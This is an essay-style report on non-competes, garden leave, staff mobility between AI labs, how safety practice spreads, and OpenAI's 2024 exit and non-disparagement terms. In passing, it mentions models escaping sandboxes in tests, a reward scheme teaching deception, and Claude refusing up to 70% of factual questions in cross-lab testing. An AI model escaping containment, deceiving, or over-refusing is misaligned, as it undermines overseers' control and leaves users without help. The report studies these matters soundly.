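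Even an outright ban might change less than the founders hope. In *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, Ward-Brennan (2026) predicts that firms would use garden leave more. A lab could replace a six-month notice period and a six-month non-compete clause with a year's notice, and the researcher would wait just as long, though on full pay. The Department for Business and Trade also expects some employers to withhold deferred pay from people who join competitors, or to share less information internally, which at an AI lab would mean more compartmentalisation.

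Macfarlanes, a London law firm, points out that an employer usually has to seek an injunction to enforce a clause against joining a rival, which is expensive, and that the clause quickly loses its value while the case continues. A well-funded rival may therefore be willing to hire someone early and take the risk, but the researcher may be unwilling because she could have to defend the case herself.

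### Leaving a lab in London or San Francisco

For example, two researchers do the same work for the same lab, one in London and one in San Francisco. Both resign on 1 March to join the same rival, and neither has copied anything. The London researcher has three months' notice and a six-month non-compete clause, so the lab puts her on garden leave until 1 June. If her contract deducts garden leave from the non-compete period, as many do, she can start on 1 September. Otherwise she has to wait until 1 December. The San Francisco researcher gives two weeks' notice and starts on 15 March.

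A researcher who leaves a London lab and one who leaves a San Francisco lab both lose their unvested shares, and neither may use the lab's trade secrets in the new job. But the London lab has six to nine months for its plans to go out of date before the researcher joins a rival, while the San Francisco lab has two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew under California's rules, which shows that a leading lab can prosper without non-compete clauses, although it may still be hurt when people leave.

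The London researcher might try to avoid her clause by taking the rival's job in San Francisco. Section 16600.5 appears to help her, because it forbids a former employer to enforce a void clause even if the employee signed it and worked outside California. If her old employer is a Californian company such as Google, a Californian court may also have real power over it. But an English court does not have to follow Californian law and could still order her not to start the job, so she would be risking it by relying on a statute whose reach abroad is uncertain.

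## What does staff movement do for innovation and for safety practice?

A researcher who leaves a San Francisco lab can start at a rival two weeks later, with what she learned still fresh. This hurts her old lab and helps the rival. Economists have spent decades studying whether everyone else benefits too, mostly by looking at engineers and inventors in other industries. They have fairly good evidence that barriers to movement reduce innovation. The evidence that movement also spreads safety practices is much more limited.

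### Silicon Valley and Route 128

Silicon Valley once had a serious rival in the electronics companies along Route 128, a highway around Boston. Over about two decades, technology employment grew from 60,000 to 265,000 in Silicon Valley but reached only 150,000 along Route 128, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Cultural Difference With Bottom-Line Effects*. In 1990, Silicon Valley had 39 of the country's 100 fastest-growing electronics companies, and Route 128 had four.

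The political scientist AnnaLee Saxenian drew on more than a hundred interviews to explain the difference in *Regional Advantage*. She argued that Silicon Valley's industry was decentralised but cooperative, whereas large, self-sufficient companies dominated Route 128. PBN's *Noncompete-clause tyranny* quotes her as saying that Silicon Valley companies tried suing former employees, got little from it, and came to accept high turnover as part of doing business. Data General, a leading computer maker on Route 128, continued to sue employees who left.

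In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), the law professor Ronald Gilson traced Silicon Valley's rapid job changes to California's refusal to enforce non-compete clauses, which Massachusetts did enforce. If Gilson is right, other states could copy part of Silicon Valley's success by changing a statute, which is much easier than changing a culture.

Two regions are not enough to settle this, because they differed in many other ways. For example, Route 128 depended heavily on minicomputers just as personal computers were replacing them. Later researchers found that computer workers changed jobs more often in California than elsewhere, but warned that local culture might be the reason.

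### Michigan's accidental experiment

Michigan provided a better test. A 1905 law had made non-compete clauses void there, much as in California. In March 1985 the legislature repealed it as part of a general reform of competition law, apparently without realising that this would make non-competes enforceable. More than 20 pages of legislative analysis never mention them, and a lawyer who practised in the state at the time remembered the change as "really out of the blue". Legislators were therefore unlikely to be responding to changes already happening in inventors' careers.

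Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, followed 98,468 inventors who had patented before Michigan began to enforce noncompete clauses, either there or in ten other states that did not enforce them. They counted a job change when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company, and compared the trend in job changes in Michigan with that in the other states.

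Michigan inventors became less mobile relative to the others. *Employee Non-compete Agreements*, Marx's later review of the research, puts the drop at about 8%, and at roughly twice that for inventors whose skills were specialised or tied to their employer. The 2008 draft had estimated 19.8% for inventors outside the car industry, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Career histories built from patents also miss any job in which the inventor patented nothing.

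The result for specialists is the most relevant to AI labs. A general programmer bound by a non-compete clause can work in another industry, but someone who specializes in training very large language models has few possible employers other than her lab's direct competitors.

Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, found that Michigan's enforcement of non-competes drove some inventors to states where the clauses were void. The effect was stronger among those who collaborated more and whose work had more influence. One Michigan lawyer said employers had liked non-competes as a "hiring shield" until they realised they had also lost a "hiring sword".

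### More research spending, fewer patents

Fewer job changes matter to the public mainly if they reduce innovation. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) examined this using a measure of how easily employers could enforce noncompete clauses in each US state from 1991 to 2014. When a state made enforcement easier by an average amount, its inventors produced 16–18% fewer patents, weighted by citations from later patents. The effect grew over time and lasted at least ten years.

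Patents also fell in pharmaceuticals and medical devices, where companies patent almost everything because rivals can take a product apart and copy it. This suggests that companies weren't just patenting less because their secrets had become safer. The inventions didn't just move to other states either. Johnson and colleagues estimate that if every state tightened its law by the average amount, patenting in a typical field would fall by 23% nationwide. Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, also found a fall, which was largest for the most novel patents.

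Employers argue that they will invest less if their staff can leave and take the results with them, and the evidence supports them. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, stricter enforcement led listed companies to spend 10.4% more on research and development relative to their size. The economist Evan Starr found in 2019 that employers also train more workers where courts enforce non-competes, though they pay lower wages. Jeffers (2024), in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship*, used LinkedIn careers to show that established companies that depend on skilled staff buy more equipment when it is harder for those staff to leave. But fewer new companies start in the same sectors.

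At the listed companies that spent 10.4% more on research, citation-weighted patents still fell by nearly a third. Patents that built on other companies' work fell twice as much as those that did not, which suggests that knowledge had stopped spreading between employers.

Fewer job changes may not explain all of the 16–18% fall in patents. Inventors' moves fell by only 3.5%, an estimate on the edge of statistical significance. Research on the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets courts block such moves, suggests another explanation. *Trade secrets and innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) tracked more than 350,000 inventors and found that they produced less valuable work after courts in their state accepted the doctrine. The study tested whether ideas had stopped mixing between companies and found no support for this. The results fit better with a loss of motivation, because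 an inventor who can't easily take another job has less reason to impress other employers.

If this is right, the freedom to leave improves the work of even those who stay. It would also mean job changes spread less knowledge than the Silicon Valley story suggests, which matters for safety practice.

### Protecting secrets without blocking moves

Some trade secret rules punish people who take or misuse a secret, while others stop people from taking a job. The evidence is more favorable to the first kind. Most US states adopted statutes that let companies sue over stolen secrets. Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, found that these statutes were associated with about 3% more research spending in pharmaceuticals and computers, but with no significant change in soap or industrial machinery.

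A study described in ScienceBlog's *Your Boss Is Probably Not Losing Sleep Over Your Trade Secrets* found that inevitable disclosure also raises capital investment, by 3.5%, but workers could expect their pay to grow less over their careers. The doctrine seems to keep people in their jobs. In *Trade Secrets Law and Engineer/Scientist Mobility*, Png and Samila found that engineers and scientists changed jobs 15% more where courts had rejected the doctrine.

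*Can You Keep a Secret?*, a study of state bans on non-competes, found that worker mobility rose after the bans, but in the long run companies filed fewer trade secret claims, even though they seemed to rely on trade secrets more. This is evidence against any fear that labs would have to sue constantly without non-competes. California's combination of free movement and enforceable trade secrets therefore looks workable, at least in ordinary industries.

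### Are AI labs like other companies?

Research on staff movement between AI employers is only starting. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to map moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The top tenth of companies received 55.8% of the AI staff who changed employers in 2010 and 73% in 2022. But in the United States, about 27% of the companies at the centre of the network left that central group each year, compared with fewer than 10% in the network for other jobs.

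This suggests that free movement can help the biggest employers gather talent and can also let newcomers displace them. However, the data are a weak guide to today's labs because they end in 2022 and include many AI jobs at banks, retailers and carmakers.

The older studies' findings may also apply less strongly to AI labs. An engineer who left a chip company in the 1980s could start a competitor with modest funding, but a researcher with a new training method needs enormous computing power to use it fully. Patents are a poor measure of labs' progress because labs keep so much secret.

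These studies treat faster innovation as a benefit. A reader who thinks AI is already advancing faster than anyone can make it safe could accept every result and conclude that labs should keep their staff longer. For that reader, free movement is worth having only if it spreads safety practice as well as better training methods.

### Has safety practice moved with people?

A new employer has different reasons to adopt the technical advances and the safety practices that a recruit knows. If she knows how to train a better model for the same money, her managers will want to use that knowledge immediately. But they may decide that a safety test her old lab ran before each release takes too long, and not adopt it.

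The clearest case of a practice moving with people is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Chris Olah did early work on it at Google, then led a team at OpenAI that published detailed studies of the parts of image-recognition models. He left to help found Anthropic in 2021, and within a year he and his new colleagues were publishing similar studies of language models. Neel Nanda, who worked with him there, later went to Google DeepMind to lead its interpretability team. These researchers continued the same line of work under new employers, so their moves very likely made a difference. But they also published their methods, and OpenAI carried on with interpretability after Olah left. The moves explain why Anthropic started early and with experienced people, but they don't show that other labs would otherwise have ignored the subject.

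Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread through joint research and publication as well as staff movement. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers developed an important version together and published it in 2017, so both labs had it before anyone changed jobs. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who worked on that paper at OpenAI, later took their experience to Anthropic. Jan Leike, a co-author at DeepMind, moved to OpenAI in 2021 and to Anthropic in 2024. The method would probably have spread quickly without these moves, because it makes models more useful to customers as well as easier to control.

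Safety researchers have continued to move between companies. Andrea Vallone, who had led work at OpenAI on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress, joined Anthropic in January 2026. A month later, Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to run OpenAI's work on preparing for severe risks. Scandinaro's move is more relevant here because someone in charge of a programme can introduce a practice instead of only recommending it. The public record doesn't show which of OpenAI's later decisions, if any, came from what he had learned at Anthropic.

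Labs also recruit from outside the industry. Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to help Anthropic design the document describing the character it wants its models to have (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

*Pathways to AGI* (2026), which maps careers at the leading labs, describes a mostly one-way flow in which people who care about safety leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new companies, while the commercially minded stay or return. It concludes that safety research at Anthropic will have little direct effect on OpenAI's models. Scandinaro's move is an exception, and the conclusion doesn't account for OpenAI being able to read Anthropic's papers. Still, if the pattern holds, staff movement concentrates safety knowledge more than it spreads it.

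### How safety frameworks spread

A frontier safety framework is a lab's published account of which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta and xAI published versions in February 2025.

The timing and the personnel suggest that these safety frameworks didn't spread between labs through people changing jobs. OpenAI's framework came from a team led by Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from MIT, rather than from someone hired from Anthropic. Much of the thinking was already public. In May 2023 researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other organisations had written a joint paper on testing models for extreme risks. Anthropic also took advice from ARC Evals (now METR), an outside group that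 promoted such frameworks. Its leaders had worked at OpenAI, so earlier job changes did help to create the idea of such frameworks.

Governments also pushed companies to publish safety policies. Britain asked the leading companies to publish theirs before its summit in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to produce frameworks, including several with no close connection to Anthropic's staff. By 2025 California had passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish theirs.

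These forces spread a type of document, but they may not spread the practice it describes. Two labs can publish similar frameworks and test with very different care, and someone who has run the tests at both would know the difference. Looser standards can spread too. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones.

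No study of safety practice provides evidence as strong as the Michigan experiment. A good study might compare what labs did before and after safety staff arrived, using labs that hired none as a control group. The result might still be unclear, because there are few labs, they change quickly, and most of their practice is hidden. On current evidence, staff movement very likely contributed to interpretability work, plausibly contributed to training from human feedback, and probably played a secondary role in safety frameworks.

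### The same people carry other secrets

Anthropic's founding is also the best example of what worries critics of free movement. Its founders included Brown, lead author of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had studied how models improve as they grow. They used the experience they took with them to build a direct competitor to OpenAI.

Whether the public gained depends on what would have happened without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. Defenders can point to its published research, the framework that others imitated, and the option it gives researchers who are unhappy at other employers. Critics can respond that it added a competitor to a race its own leaders call dangerous. Anthropic says it had a version of Claude in 2022 and held it back partly to avoid speeding up that race. It released Claude in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.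 The founders' caution evidently made a difference for a while, but they could not control the pace of the race on their own.

Uneven incentives strengthen this objection. A rival will use a better training method because it is profitable, but will use a better safety test only if its managers care about safety or are required to use it. Free movement may therefore spread capability secrets faster than safety practice. However, labs often reach the same capabilities independently, so blocking moves may delay rivals less than it appears to. Non-compete clauses also hold back both kinds of knowledge, including what a safety researcher knows about a danger that her next employer has not noticed.

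### What the old lab loses

When safety researchers change labs, their new employer gains experience that their old one loses. OpenAI dissolved its team on controlling very advanced AI in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. One of them, Leike, resumed similar work at Anthropic. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, announced his departure as the company merged safety with research. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the latest in a long line of safety staff exits and team closures. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) notes that several former OpenAI staff had already moved to Anthropic. Such a merger could bring safety staff closer to decisions about training, or leave them with managers whose main goal is a better model.

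The direction of the moves matters because a team usually gains less from its hundredth expert than from its fifth. Suppose, for example, that a safety team's value grows with the square root of its size, and that lab A has 100 experienced safety researchers while lab B has four.

| Move | Change at A | Change at B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher goes from A to B | √99 − √100 = −0.05 | √5 − √4 = +0.24 | +0.19 |
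| One researcher goes from B to A | √101 − √100 = +0.05 | √3 − √4 = −0.27 | −0.22 |

On these assumptions, safety improves overall when people move to labs with little expertise, and gets worse when they gather at the lab with the most. Unfortunately, safety researchers would probably gather there if they choose employers who share their concerns.

The calculation overstates the loss when managers were already ignoring the person who left. It also omits that managers may treat safety staff better if they know those staff can leave. Forcing people to stay would not solve the problem, since a researcher who wants to go may do little good where she is and can always leave the industry.

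### Spreading safety practice without moving people

Publication is the cheapest alternative to staff movement and reaches the most people, including those at labs that no safety researcher wants to join. It works well for methods that others can reproduce from a description, but less well for judgement, such as recognising when an alarming test result probably comes from a fault in the test. Researchers also rarely publish what failed, and labs hold back details that would help competitors or attackers.

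Joint testing shows each lab what its own tests have missed. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more and got more wrong.

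The labs learned this without handing over their weights or training methods. But the exercise was small, and it covered models already available to customers, not the stronger ones inside each company. Its effect is also unclear. OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-5, did better on several of the weaknesses, but the company had its own reasons to work on them. Commercial rivalry was another obstacle. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of use, but said access for safety testing would continue.

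Labs can also warn each other privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Private sharing suits information that would be dangerous to publish, such as a new way of getting past a model's safeguards. It can also be faster than staff movement, because a warning can arrive within days, while a departing researcher might be on garden leave for months. But members decide what to report, and they have little reason to volunteer embarrassing failures. Outsiders can't see the warnings, so they can't tell whether anyone acted on them.

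Outside testers can offer some of what a person learns by working at several labs. METR and Britain's AI Security Institute have each tested models from more than one company, so their staff can notice when one lab skips a check that another finds useful. They can pass on the check without revealing how either lab trains its models. But what they learn depends on what each lab lets them see, and a lab that would not hire a critic may also refuse to let one test its models.

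## How have confidentiality and exit agreements kept employees silent?

Employees see far more of a lab than outside testers do, but their contracts limit what they can tell others. Some of these contracts protect technical secrets, while others mainly protect the company's reputation. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a contract of the second kind.

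### What each agreement forbids

Suppose an engineer knows how her lab trained a model and that the model failed a safety test. She complained about the launch, and her manager demoted her.

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids her to share confidential information. She can't explain the training method to a rival, and if the NDA defines confidential information broadly, she can't tell anyone about the failed test either. A non-disparagement clause forbids her to criticise the company. Under a strict one, she couldn't call the launch reckless even if the lab itself had published the test result. A release is a promise to give up legal claims, so after signing one she couldn't sue over the demotion.

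Only the NDA protects secrets. A former employee who revealed the lab's training method in an article criticising the lab would break her NDA, so a non-disparagement clause would not protect the method any further. A release protects the company from lawsuits. Companies can have good reason to want one, since it lets both sides close a dispute, but they usually pay for it, for instance with a few months' salary.

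Companies also use NDAs to protect their reputations. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) quotes a contract from the Weinstein Company, the film company at the centre of a sexual abuse scandal, that made non-public information about its executives' "personal, social, or business activities" confidential. The paper also cites a survey in which NDAs covered 57% of American workers.

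### OpenAI's exit papers

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work as well as people). *OpenAI Exodus*, an account of that spring's departures, reports that he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement and gave up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth. Even without signing, he was still bound by his existing non-disclosure agreement.

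OpenAI's exit papers (OpenAI, 2024) gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested equity, but the release itself lapsed after seven days. Employees who signed received nothing beyond the equity they had already earned.

Employees who signed the agreement gave up their legal claims over past events, including whistleblowing claims. They also promised not to make disparaging statements calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. This promise had no end date and no exception for true statements. They had to keep the terms secret from everyone except their lawyers, accountants, tax advisers and immediate families, and were liable if any of these people disclosed them.

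The release also had a confidentiality section, which covered far more than trade secrets. "Proprietary information" included OpenAI's policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies", and employees needed written consent from the chief operating officer to disclose any of it. Someone who broke the agreement could lose the equity and owe OpenAI damages and legal fees. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that this liability was unlimited, so a critical blog post could in principle ruin its author financially.

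On 17 May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed OpenAI's lifelong ban on criticism and its threat to equity. Sam Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision.

Vox then published leaked documents that made this harder to believe. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity, and those papers gave the company wide powers to cancel the equity or prevent people from selling it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter containing the 60-day warning. He said the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. A signature doesn't prove that an executive read every clause, but OpenAI's staff were using these clauses to pressure people.

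When one departing OpenAI employee asked for two more weeks to review the exit papers, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity." Most of the former employees signed, but a second employee declined and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity but told him he couldn't take part in future share sales. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees depend on the company to arrange sales, and he might have kept equity he could not sell. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

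On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce their non-disparagement terms. It also promised to remove these terms from its standard exit papers, according to NBC Los Angeles (2024). Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, should therefore have kept his equity after all. OpenAI did not release employees from mutual non-disparagement agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering a majority of past employees. Those released were still bound by their non-disclosure agreements.

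If OpenAI never cancelled any equity, it kept the threat in place for the five years after 2019 without having to carry it out. It is hard to tell how many people the threat silenced, since some who stayed quiet may have had no criticism to make and others may have forgotten the clause.

### The complaint to the SEC

Whistleblowers from OpenAI also filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets and forbids companies from obstructing reports to it. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that they wrote to the SEC's chair on 1 July 2024 to ask for swift enforcement. They alleged that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the payments that the law offers whistleblowers. OpenAI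 answered that its whistleblower policy protected such reports and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms.

The 2024 release gives the complaint some support. It expressly allowed former employees to file charges with government agencies and give them information. But the confidentiality section, several pages later, required the chief operating officer's consent for disclosures and didn't repeat this exception. Former employees also gave up any money they might recover from an agency's case, which may or may not have included an SEC award, since the agency pays those itself. A lawyer might well conclude that the release allowed reports to the SEC, but someone with seven days to decide and no lawyer could easily think it prohibited them.

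Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint in a letter to Altman on 1 August. He asked for copies of any revised agreements and the number of times since 2023 that employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). A high number would suggest that staff thought they needed permission, but a low number would be harder to interpret because people who are afraid to report may also be afraid to ask.

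### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, and two at Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. They argued that labs know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to share it with governments. Ordinary whistleblower laws concentrate on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked the labs for four commitments:

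1. A lab will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies and the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

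The commitment on publishing confidential information goes furthest. The signatories accepted that nobody should release such information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if there is one. Until a lab has one, employees would be free to go to the public. They didn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate, or when it has failed.

The "Right to Warn" open letter expressly protected trade secrets only in its commitment on open criticism. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, a signatory, defines confidential information as anything non-public about the company, which includes trade secrets as well as internal discussions and safety systems that give no competitive advantage. Read literally, the letter's commitment on disclosing confidential information could therefore protect someone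 who published a training method because they couldn't explain the danger without it.

In a statement quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems". It agreed that debate about the technology was crucial and said employees could already use an anonymous hotline. In that statement, it did not address the four commitments.

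A lab could object that employees would decide for themselves what counts as a risk. Saunders defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it. That definition would cover a complaint about almost any product. If one in a thousand employees misjudged a risk badly enough to publish secrets, a lab of 5,000 would have five such employees.

But someone has to make the judgement, and a broad NDA leaves it to the company that wants to sell the product. Raising a concern internally or with a regulator first would also give others a chance to correct a mistake. The objection is a convincing reason not to let individuals publish training methods, but a much weaker reason to stop them from telling people that a model failed a test. A narrower commitment could protect only people who reasonably believed the danger was serious and who revealed no more than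 they needed to. Courts are used to applying such standards.

Some readers found the signatories' revelations thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in a newspaper interview was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggested that the signatories' contracts might have stopped them from giving more detail. They might also have had nothing worse to tell, and the contracts made it impossible for outsiders to know which was true.

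### What other labs said about their terms

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had never tied non-disparagement clauses to vested equity, but had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He acknowledged that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and said the company had been removing the clauses since 1 June.

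McCandlish added that anyone who had signed one of these agreements was free to say so, and regretted that some had been "unclear on this point". One reader replied that the agreements they had seen were perfectly clear, and forbade employees to reveal that the clause existed. McCandlish then said that people could now talk about having signed, even if a non-disclosure term had previously prevented it. He did not deny that such terms had existed, which suggests that the reader was right about at least some agreements. Anthropic would still honour its own obligations under mutual agreements.

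Much less is public about the terms labs use in 2026, apart from Google DeepMind's disputed lifelong ban on criticism. The 2024 statements by OpenAI and Anthropic are promises about their standard agreements. They don't show what either company has since agreed with individual employees, particularly in settlements, where both sides often want confidentiality.

### Why unenforceable terms still deter people

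A court might have refused to enforce much of OpenAI's release. But Wilf-Townsend (2025) explains that the law usually doesn't penalise a company for including an unenforceable term. Most contracts never reach a court and most people assume the terms are binding, so the company can still benefit from such a term.

The best evidence comes from non-compete clauses. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a 2014 survey of about 11,500 American workers and found that employees with non-competes were less likely to move to competitors, even in states where courts do not enforce the clauses. An earlier draft, *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (2018), reports that non-competes were a factor in rejecting about 40% of the job offers these employees received from competitors. Employees whose company had reminded them of the clause were 39 percentage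 points more likely to turn down an offer because of it.

Many employees also misunderstand the law. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees tend to think even clearly void non-competes bind them. According to a review in Jotwell, about 70% of employees in states that do not enforce these clauses believed they were enforceable, compared with about 75% in states that do.

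These surveys can't fully separate cause from effect, because companies may choose to remind the employees who seem most likely to leave. Two-thirds of people who had ever signed a non-compete also said it had never affected their decisions about changing jobs.

In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) ran an experiment to isolate the effect of non-competes. They worked with a finance company that made about 14,000 offers of short-term work to freelance recruiters. The contracts were randomly assigned to have no non-compete, one on page seven, or one displayed prominently, and all included an NDA. A competitor then offered the recruiters work and gave them chances to share the first company's confidential material.

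Removing the non-compete increased moves to the competitor by 36–52%, and the effect appeared even in states where the clause was void. Removing it made no detectable difference to how many secrets leaked. The clause had no measurable effect until the first company sent a message reminding people of their obligations. Half of those who opened a contract with the clause on page seven spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page.

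The secrets in this experiment were worth far less than an AI lab's secrets, so the result on leaks may not apply to a researcher who knows a valuable training method. The result on reminders seems more relevant, because an exit letter is also a reminder, and OpenAI's letter mentioned the employee's equity.

### What happened when states narrowed NDAs

Better evidence about employees' speech comes from three states that barred employers from using contracts to hide certain kinds of workplace misconduct. The laws took effect in California and New Jersey in 2019 and in Illinois in 2020. Sockin and colleagues studied millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. They compared how reviews changed after the laws in industries that used NDAs heavily and in those that used them less, then compared these changes with those in other states.

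*Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2026) examines workers' reviews of their employers. Average ratings fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Reviewers wrote about 8% more about their employers' faults and no more about their good points. In the study's 2022 draft, they also became 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, which suggests that they were less afraid of retaliation.

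Workplaces could have become worse at the same time, though the laws gave employers no obvious reason to treat people worse. The #MeToo movement against sexual harassment complicates the findings more, because it both prompted the laws and encouraged people to speak. The researchers attributed 20–30% of the effects on ratings and concealment to news coverage of NDAs.

After US states narrowed NDAs, employees also seem to have told more to regulators and journalists, who have more power than job seekers. *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* (Cheng, Li and Yang) found that US safety regulators made significantly more inspections in response to whistleblowers. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found more press articles about the affected companies, especially about legal issues and social responsibility. The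 articles were more negative, and share prices reacted more strongly to them, so investors apparently learned something new.

Mark Gough of Penn State University studied New Jersey's law and found that few employees or managers knew about it, according to Legal Dive. The law's main side effect was that employers' lawyers recommended non-disparagement clauses more often, because these seemed a safer way to protect a company's reputation. A law that restricts only one kind of agreement may therefore lead companies to use another.

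None of these studies is about AI labs. Lab researchers can afford better legal advice than most workers, which should make them harder to bluff, but they may also have much more to lose. Suppose a former employee holds $2 million in vested equity and thinks there is a 5% chance that the lab will take it if she publishes a critical article. Her expected loss is $100,000, and she probably earns nothing from the article, so she may reasonably stay silent even though she thinks the threat is very likely empty.

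### Wording that protects secrets and leaves safety information free

A lab can protect its weights and algorithmic secrets with much narrower terms than OpenAI's. The three clauses below are illustrations, and a lawyer would need to adapt them to local law. The first defines what is secret:

> The employee will keep secret the company's model weights, source code, customers' personal data, and unpublished methods that would help another organisation build or train a model. Confidential information does not include the existence or seriousness of a danger, the results of safety tests, incidents, or failures to keep the company's published commitments.

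OpenAI's 2024 definition started from everything private about the business. This one starts from what a competitor could use, so an employee doesn't need permission to reveal that a model failed a test. It doesn't deal with warnings that depend on technical detail, such as a complaint that a particular reward scheme teaches a model to deceive. A second clause could cover these:

> An employee who reasonably believes that a model poses a serious danger may give a lawyer or a responsible public authority the technical details needed to explain the danger, but not the model weights. The employee will not publish those details or instructions that would help someone misuse a model.

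The third clause removes the pressure to sign something broader on the way out:

> Former employees keep their vested equity and may all sell it on the same terms, whether or not they sign an exit agreement or criticise the company.

Together, the clauses would have these effects:

| What the employee wants to share | With the public | With a responsible authority |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model weights | No | No |
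| A reward scheme that seems to teach deception | The danger, but not the method | Yes, in detail |
| How often a model escaped its sandbox in tests | Yes | Yes |
| The exact steps it used to escape | No | Yes |
| A manager's decision to skip a test that the lab had publicly promised | Yes | Yes |

A lab may complain that this exposes too much about its managers. It could reasonably add protection for legal advice and colleagues' private lives, but a general ban on describing internal discussions would bring back most of the problem.

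The wording also has to be easy to understand. OpenAI's release preserved certain employee rights "to the extent that such rights cannot be waived by agreement", which means little to readers who don't already know employment law. An exception on page seven of a contract won't reassure many people if they spend only a few seconds on that page. A lab could instead put it at the top of the exit letter, with examples of what former employees are free to say. In the recruiters' experiment, reminding people of their obligations changed their behaviour, but the researchers did not test whether reminding them of their freedoms would do the same.

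## Which disclosures does the law protect?

A lab can promise in a contract not to punish employees who report a danger, but some laws protect employees from retaliation for certain reports even without such a promise. Whether a report is a "protected disclosure" depends on its content, who receives it and what the reporter believes. Most American employees need this legal protection because they work "at will", which means the company can dismiss them for any reason that no law forbids.

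No general federal whistleblower law covers private companies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal statutes instead protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing and do not cover most warnings about AI safety.

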